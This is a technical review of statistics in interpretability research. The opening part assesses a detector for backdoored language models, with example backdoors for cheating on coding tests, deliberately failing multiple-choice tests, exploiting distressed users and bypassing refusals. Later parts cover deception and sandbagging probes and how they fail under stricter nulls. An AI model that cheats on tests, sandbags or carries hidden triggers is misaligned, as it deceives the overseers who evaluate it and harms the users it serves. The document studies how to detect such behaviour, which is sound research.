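In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for behaviour that a model shows only in response to a trigger. In their main example, they trained a Qwen model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Their detector doesn't require knowledge of the trigger.

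They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary conversations from WildChat until its activations match the suspect's at every layer. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, but gets almost no training on prompts that involve the trigger. They then give both models new prompts and add up the remaining mismatch at the final token across layers. One version of the score uses Euclidean distance and the other cosine distance. A large mismatch means that the suspect is doing something the clean model didn't learn to imitate.

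The test prompts come in 518 groups of ten, on subjects from education policy to bereavement. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote them without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. All 12 suspects share the same 518 groups. For each suspect, Claude also rated every group's relevance to the hidden behaviour from 0 to 10.

### Scoring the ranking

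The main metric, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), is higher when a ranking places relevant groups nearer the top. It divides each group's rating by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for the best possible order.

The Qwen2.5 results, from a test for censorship of political topics, are an example. The paper doesn't list the groups' relevance ratings, but its published values fit two relevant groups rated 9 and 4. The best order would give 9/1 + 4/1.585 = 11.52. If the group rated 9 ranks second and the other falls outside the top ten, the top-ten score is (9/1.585)/11.52 = 0.49, which matches the Euclidean result. If it ranks seventh instead, the score is (9/3)/11.52 = 0.26, which matches the cosine result. Elsewhere in the paper, the group about politically sensitive topics in China ranks first, so the figures may come from different runs.

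For a baseline, Haselhorst and colleagues shuffled the order of the groups 20,000 times. With cosine distance, the Harry Potter ranking had an nDCG of 0.776, which chance can't plausibly explain, since the shuffles averaged 0.181 with a standard deviation of 0.049.

The number of relevant groups also limits how small the p-value can be. A model called OLMo, trained to cheat on coding tests, has only one relevant group. That group ranked first, which gives a perfect nDCG of 1.00. A random order would put it first with probability 1/518, or 0.0019, yet the paper gives p < 0.001 for all ten suspects in its comparison.

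### The Harry Potter groups

The paper's figure for this backdoor plots the average mismatch of all 518 groups, fits a normal curve and marks the top 5%. Two groups that don't trigger the backdoor lie in that region. The prompts in one ask about Harry Potter without expressing obsession (z-score 6.06), and those in the other express obsession with another fictional franchise (z-score 2.74). The researchers conclude that the signal extends to prompts that resemble the trigger.

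But in any model, 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5%. A Bonferroni correction for 518 groups raises the threshold to a z-score of about 3.73, which the Harry Potter group passes and the franchise group doesn't. If all 518 scores were independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the highest would average about 3.05, and 1.6 groups would reach 2.74 on average.

The same recalculation for other groups that the researchers highlight, using cosine distance, gives:

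| Hidden behaviour | Highlighted group | z-score | Groups expected this high by chance | Passes Bonferroni? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits emotional distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.77 | Far below 0.001 | Yes |
| Exploits emotional distress | Financial crisis | 3.99 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Political slant towards federal officials | Education policy | 3.14 | 0.4 | No |
| Political slant towards federal officials | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.01 | 0.7 | No |
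| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | Multiple-choice questions | 12.74 | Far below 0.001 | Yes |
| Cheats on coding tests | Automated grading criteria | 8.93 | Far below 0.001 | Yes |

The political backdoor requires both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. Haselhorst and colleagues interpret the two highlighted groups as recovering the two halves of this trigger. Neither z-score would be surprising as the highest of 518. But the 12 groups rated relevant to this backdoor rank high as a set, with an nDCG of 0.618, about 8 standard deviations above the average shuffle. The ranking as a whole contains a signal, but an auditor can't tell from these two z-scores which of the top groups to trust.

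The corrected cutoff again depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. It would be 6.05 for a Laplace distribution, which the Harry Potter group would barely pass, and 8.2 for an exponential one. A rank test can't give a p-value below 1/518 (about 0.002), which is far above the 0.0001 that Bonferroni requires.

### Two null distributions and a z-score of 204

The paper's main table gives a z-score of 204 for prompts that trigger the Harry Potter backdoor, but this is on a different scale from the 6.06 in the figure. The 204 is in standard deviations of single prompts from a held-out harmless set, while the 6.06 is in standard deviations of the 518 group averages. The figure's mean and standard deviation are calculated from every group, including the one being scored, so no z-score on that scale can exceed 517/√518 = 22.7.

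The China group in Qwen2.5 has a cosine z-score of 5.01 in the table and 3.60 in the figure. If both use the same prompts and have similar means, group averages vary about 1.4 times as much as the single harmless prompts. Averages of ten independent prompts should vary only about a third as much as single prompts. Some subjects probably produce a larger mismatch than others for innocent reasons, and the harmless set doesn't cover that variety. The figure's null distribution is therefore better for a search across subjects.

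Under a normal distribution, a z-score of 204 would have a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁰⁶³. No set of harmless prompts could support that p-value, because it depends on the distribution's shape far beyond any observed score. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance, the same trigger prompts have a z-score of 40. For nearly aligned vectors, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so it stretches the largest mismatches. Fine-tuning also shrinks the z-score's denominator by deliberately making the mismatch on ordinary prompts small. The z-score of 204 shows that trigger prompts lie far outside the harmless sample, but it doesn't measure how improbable they are.

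### Triggers named in advance and triggers found by search

For the prompts behind the 204, the researchers also knew the trigger and tested it directly, so they needed a z-score of only 1.645 for a single test at the 5% level. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to search all 518 groups and needs 3.73.

Whether the franchise group's 2.74 is good evidence therefore depends on its purpose. Suppose the researchers predicted, before seeing any scores, that two groups close to the trigger would stand out. Correcting for two tests then gives the franchise group a p-value of 0.006, which supports the claim that the signal spreads to similar prompts. For an auditor without that prediction, the score is weak evidence because several other groups have similar scores.

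DeepSeek's result is weak by either standard. Its nDCG was 0.217 with cosine distance and 0.212 with Euclidean distance. The shuffled average was 0.158 with a standard deviation of 0.051, so both scores are only about 1.1 standard deviations above chance. The paper places the China group in the top 5%, but the top-ten nDCG is zero for both distances, so the group must rank between 11th and 26th. That gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.05 if the analyst named the group in advance, but in a search, at least ten other groups look more suspicious.

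The table's z-scores for this group are 1.76 with Euclidean distance and 0.85 with cosine distance, so only the Euclidean score is significant even in a single test at the 5% level. Qwen2.5's z-scores in the figure are higher, at 4.40 and 3.60, but only 4.40 exceeds the corrected cutoff.

As a control for Qwen2.5, Haselhorst and colleagues also ran the procedure on a base and instruction-tuned pair of Llama 2 models, and the China group scored below average. This is evidence against a general effect of instruction tuning, but a rank test with one control model can't give a p-value below 0.5.

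In a broader check, the researchers used ten suspects as controls for one another, scoring each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for every other suspect. For eight of the ten, the suspect's own ranking fitted its ratings best, compared with about one expected by chance. An exception was BEEAR-5, a model with a backdoor that bypasses its refusals. Its own ranking had an nDCG of 0.48 on its ratings, while the rankings of two other backdoored models reached 0.67 and 0.68. The groups relevant to BEEAR-5 therefore don't identify its particular backdoor.

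### Limitations the researchers report

Haselhorst and colleagues point out that one language model both wrote the prompts and rated their relevance, and that they didn't measure whether other raters would agree. They themselves chose some groups close to the triggers, which matters most for OLMo. OLMo's extra training consisted almost entirely of tasks related to grading, so any change from that training could produce a mismatch in those groups, whether or not the model had learned to cheat.

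The choice of clean model is another confound. Two separately trained models may handle sensitive requests differently for reasons other than tampering, and the researchers have no formal way to tell the difference. When they used a Llama model to imitate two of the Qwen suspects, the trigger z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models. The researchers also caution that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe, and that differences between a base model and its tuned version can't show that anyone installed censorship deliberately.

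Most results come from a single run with a fixed random seed. The paper gives the franchise group's z-score as 2.74, 3.01 and 5.01 in different places without explaining the difference. Only 5.01 would pass the correction for 518 groups. Repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds would show how much of a group's score comes from the suspect and how much from the particular run.

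## Probing results tested against stricter nulls

Beating random guessing is an easy test for a probe, because activations contain a lot of information that the model didn't have to learn. Several researchers have therefore repeated probing experiments with a harder comparison, such as an untrained network, a change of writing style or a correction for the number of tests. Some effects vanish, others shrink but remain, and some scores stay high but don't mean what the researchers first thought.

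### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced an early version of this idea, the control task, in 2019. Probes could already predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations with high accuracy. But a flexible probe might have learned the task by itself, using the activations only to identify the word, so its accuracy might have been weaker evidence that the model represents grammar than many researchers thought.

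Hewitt and Liang tested probes on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points.

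Shuffling the labels separately for each occurrence would be a weaker test, because "dog" would have a different label each time. The probe would have nothing to memorise, and almost any probe would look good by comparison. The control task is stricter because it keeps each word's label fixed and removes only the grammar.

### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the standard analysis of the time found locations in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. This happened because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

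Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result using BERT with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

Chance may explain some of the correlated components. 300 sentences have up to 299 principal components, so about 15 would pass a 5% test even if the activations were pure noise (this calculation is not in the paper). The probe's accuracy probably comes instead from the words in each sentence. An untrained BERT assigns each word a random vector, but it is the same vector every time, so the average over a sentence still depends on which words it contains. A probe can therefore learn that the vector for "dreadful" goes with bad reviews.

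A proper correction for multiple comparisons removes the salmon finding because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs. The untrained BERT does carry information about sentiment, so given enough sentences, that finding would survive any such correction. It would still be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

### Trained networks against 100 random ones

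In Appendix A, Méloux and colleagues use a stricter null that replaces shuffled labels with random networks. They train the same probe on the real network and on 100 versions with random weights, then calculate a p-value from the probe's scores with the add-one formula.

For sentiment, they trained probes on 1,000 sentences with ten-fold cross-validation. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks at the 5% level. At each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one. This probe, with this much data, therefore can't separate what BERT learned about sentiment from what can be predicted from the words alone. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the gap between the trained and random networks widened in later layers.

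For parts of speech, Méloux and colleagues predicted a tag for each token in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Only those layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. They caution that the other layers still contain grammatical information. Much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random layers, so comparing with random networks measures only what the trained network adds.

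These tests cover all 12 of BERT's layers. A Bonferroni correction would require at least 239 random networks, but a max-statistic test would work with 100.

The third experiment tested whether a model represents geography. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had reported that a linear probe can predict a place's location from a model's activations on the place's name. Méloux and colleagues repeated one of their experiments on Pythia-160M, a small open model, but this time they randomised the layers and kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, about 100 standard deviations above random guessing. After the embeddings passed through the random layers, the variance explained fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

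The effect therefore shrinks but clearly remains. The random networks differed little from one another, so even a small improvement could produce a score of 25 standard deviations, and Méloux and colleagues describe the gain in most layers as slight. Their null is also strict, because it counts the geography that the embeddings learned during training as part of the baseline. The test therefore shows whether the layers add anything, but not how much geography the model learned overall.

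### Why multiple comparisons are the easy part

Méloux and colleagues call a comparison with random networks "a very low bar". They think the problem in the salmon study had a simple statistical fix, but that interpretability research has a deeper problem because many of its questions are not identifiable. A question is identifiable if the available evidence can single out one answer. When several explanations fit the data equally well, collecting more of the same data won't help.

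Suppose a network computes an answer along two separate pathways, either of which is sufficient. Two researchers each look for the smallest set of components that preserves the answer when everything else is switched off. Either pathway passes this test, so one researcher may report pathway A and the other pathway B, and both results would be highly significant against random networks. The researchers can check their claims by switching off one pathway at a time. If the answer survives without A, the network does not depend on A alone.

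They therefore recommend that researchers state which explanations they considered, report all those that fit, estimate the uncertainty and say which nulls they ruled out. Nulls made by randomly rotating the activations or shuffling the labels take little computation, and 20 random draws are enough for a p-value as low as 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues respond to the objection that better methods will solve the problem. They reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. They don't dispute some researchers' view that a network really does implement one particular algorithm, but they point out that finding it still requires evidence that excludes the others. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because the two pathways in the example may be equally simple.

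Another proposal is to treat explanations as descriptive statistics and make no causal claims. They accept this for questions about what a network's activations look like, but many papers make the causal claim that a component performs a step. The last objection is that an explanation only has to be useful. They reply that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce dead salmons if it has no null or estimate of uncertainty. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

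For activation screening, the objection about usefulness has some merit. A monitor that detects attacks in new traffic at a known false-alarm rate is useful whether or not its signal comes from learned computation. Comparing it with random networks would still be informative. If an untrained network did equally well, that wouldn't make the monitor's alarms wrong, but a much simpler filter on the words might be enough.

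### Bias probes on easy and realistic text

Hai and Li examined the claim that language models separate demographic groups almost perfectly in their activations. The usual evidence comes from counterfactual pairs, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Hai and Li tested six models on gender, race, religion and age, and the AUROC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute.

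They then made the text more realistic by mixing in sentences that mention no demographic group. With markers in 30% of 300 sentences, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. They give a wider range of 0.55 to 0.75 for realistic text.

Most of this fall comes from the mixture. The unmarked sentences had random labels, so a probe could only guess on them. If the marked groups are far apart, only pairs in which neither sentence has a marker keep the AUROC below 1. These make up 0.7² = 49% of pairs, and the probe ranks half of them correctly by chance. The best possible AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755. The probes came within 0.03 to 0.08 of this limit, and Hai and Li attribute the remaining gap to limited training data.

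Neither the 1.0 nor the 0.7 measures the strength of a model's bias, so the drop between them doesn't mean that the models are less biased than the first test suggested. The perfect score also hides large differences in how far apart the groups are, because AUROC is already above 0.997 at four standard deviations. Separations ranged from 8 in Qwen2.5-7B to 40 in the largest GPT-2 model, with identical AUROCs. On the paraphrased templates, Qwen's separation for gender fell from 8.3 to 2.8, but its AUROC fell only to 0.984.

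The detections themselves hold up well. The 216 earlier results come from testing nine shares of marked text for each of the 24 combinations. The next table adds corrections for multiple tests to the earlier counts, all at the 5% level. The cutoffs are recalculated from their formula for 300 sentences.

| Null or correction | AUROC needed | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook standard deviation | 0.555 | 176 |
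| Standard deviation with the safety margin for cross-validation | 0.577 | 162 |
| The same, with Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.584 | 159 |
| The same, with Bonferroni | 0.664 | 109 |

Benjamini–Hochberg removes only three detections because most of the tests have a real signal, which keeps its cutoff lenient. Bonferroni removes 53. Even an ideal probe would miss the Bonferroni cutoff on average if fewer than about 18% of the sentences had markers, so those losses mostly reflect the number of sentences. All the detections in the main comparison, on counterfactual pairs and on text with 30% markers, survive Bonferroni.

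Correction matters much more when there is no signal. In Hai and Li's noise experiment, the chance of at least one false positive in a family of 24 tests was 83% to 95% with the textbook standard deviation, and at most 3% with the safety margin and Bonferroni correction.

More flexible probes didn't recover the missing performance. Linear probes detected the signal in 69 of 72 settings, while two kinds of nonlinear probe detected it in 46 and 53.

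### Deception probes and writing style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, the probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of at least 0.998, but they failed when the style changed. A machine-written summary of the paper lists eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, slang and sarcastic, and gives an average AUROC of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

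Kumar retrained the probes for both models with some of the styles included, and they averaged 0.979 and 0.983 on styles left out of training. The information was still in the activations, but the original probes had relied on features that happened to work for one style. The earlier result therefore does not show that larger models hide their deception better.

Kumar also tested whether the probes measure uncertainty instead of deception, since a model that is lying might be less sure of its next word. The correlation between probe scores and uncertainty was at most 0.454, and removing the influence of uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty accounts for little of the probes' performance.

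Using permutation baselines, Kumar found no dimensions within any type of deception that separated honest from deceptive responses significantly better than shuffled labels did. Yet probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Kumar attributes this to many features contributing, each too weak to pass the threshold alone.

Weak signals can add up across components. If honest and deceptive responses differ by one standard deviation along each of five independent directions, each direction alone has an AUROC of 0.76. Together, the five directions separate the groups by √5 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.94. A null result for single components therefore doesn't rule out a strong combined signal, so the combined signal needs its own permutation test.

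Kumar rejects the hypothesis that deception lies along a single direction, partly because probes limited to one dimension had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. This part of the argument is weak. According to the summary, those dimensions were principal components, which follow the largest variation in the data, whether or not deception causes it. A linear probe with an AUROC of 0.998 also projects activations onto a single direction, but a better one. The stronger evidence is that probes trained on one type of deception failed on others, even after Kumar allowed for differences in the best layer.

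A probe can also transfer with the wrong sign. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one version of their deception probe on simple role-playing scenarios. The LessWrong post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* took probes trained on role-playing and tested them on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. In five models, the AUROCs were between about 0.16 and 0.27, with standard errors of at most 0.016. A one-sided test for high AUROC would not detect this signal, even though the AUROCs are at least 14 standard errors from chance. Reversing the probe scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but an operator would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them.

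Even the labels on clean data are questionable. Honest and deceptive responses had different system prompts, and according to the summary, 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because models sometimes answered correctly after being told to lie. A probe that separates these groups perfectly therefore seems to detect the instruction to lie more than lying itself.

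Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that only count short sequences of words performed comparably to such probes. Experiments on datasets stripped of harmful meaning showed that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. This would help explain why accuracy fell when Fomin left whole datasets out of training. For such probes, a word-counting baseline is a much stricter null than chance.

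### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Language model researchers usually call the atoms of a sparse autoencoder "features". To judge whether features are meaningful, they often use automated interpretability. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation of it. A model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active, and the AUROC of these predictions is the feature's score.

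In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high interpretability scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was wider in the smallest models.

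In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise at each occurrence, so that "dog" no longer had a consistent vector. Scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks' scores came from keeping a consistent vector for each token, which is enough to produce features that respond to a single word. For example, random versions of the largest model had features for "trainers", "papers" and "Fest", which are easy to explain.

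To separate these simple features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy increased in the later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random models. Some features in the trained model had both high entropy and good explanations, which suggests that they track more than a particular word.

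A high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found computation the model learned, but Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* accepts the result but attributes part of it to the scoring pipeline, and notes that the sampled features from random models respond to single tokens.

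Later tests support this reading. On Pythia-1B, *SAEBench* (2025) found that autoencoder features from the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than features from a model with random weights. The trained model did much better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can predict a concept. But probes on random models start from lower accuracy, so part of that gap may have little to do with the autoencoders. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores for a GPT-2 with random weights, but the autoencoder's features did not recur when the researchers retrained it with different random seeds.

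Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, another fixed the pattern of inputs that activate each feature, and a third let directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders:

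| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are only partly random, because the rest of each autoencoder still learns from the data. In the version with limited movement, a direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. That is a strong alignment in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Good scores from this version therefore don't show that learning was unnecessary.

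Korznikov and colleagues found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features that produced them. Their result is harder to dismiss because they used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

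Some measures pass tests against stricter nulls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores for how well features match human-labelled concepts dropped sharply in both controls, but another measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

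*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also reports a result that holds up when compared with random networks. Its method looks for features directly in a model's activation coordinates, without training an autoencoder, and requires a score of at least 0.75. It found none of 175 features in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. Overall scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for the random ones. The gap is large, but the researchers used only one random network per model. If we count each model as one pair, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2³ = 0.125. More random networks would show how much the baseline varies.

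The medical question-answering probes described earlier also have AUROCs well above those of the best layer with shuffled labels, which is a stricter null.

### Claims, nulls and outcomes

| Source | Claim | Original null | Stricter null | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-salmon study | Brain locations respond to emotional scenes | Each location tested separately | Correction for all locations | Nothing; the effect vanishes |
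| Méloux and colleagues | BERT's layers encode sentiment | Random guessing | 100 random networks | No significant difference at any layer |
| Méloux and colleagues | BERT's layers encode parts of speech | Most common tag | 100 random networks | A smaller effect, in the middle layers only |
| Méloux and colleagues | Pythia's layers encode geography | Random guessing | Random layers with trained embeddings | A smaller effect, clear in the final layers |
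| Hai and Li | Probes detect demographic markers | Textbook standard deviation, 176 detections | Safety margin and correction for 216 tests | 159 detections with Benjamini–Hochberg, 109 with Bonferroni |
| Hai and Li | An AUROC of 1.0 measures how strongly a model encodes bias | Chance, on counterfactual pairs | Text with 30% markers | The signal, at 0.67 to 0.73; the claim about its meaning fails |
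| Kumar | Probes detect deception | Chance, on clean data | New writing styles | The signal, after retraining on varied styles; the original probes fail |
| Wang and colleagues | Probes detect harmful meaning | Chance | Word-sequence counts | The accuracy; the claim about its meaning fails |
| Heap and colleagues | High scores indicate learned features | Chance | Random transformers | The scores; the claim about their meaning fails |
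| Korznikov and colleagues | Good scores show that an autoencoder found real features | No random baseline | Partly random autoencoders | Small advantages on three of four measures; the claim about their meaning fails |
| *The Signs Were Always There* | Single coordinates or small groups of them encode concepts | Chance | One random network per model | Most of the effect |
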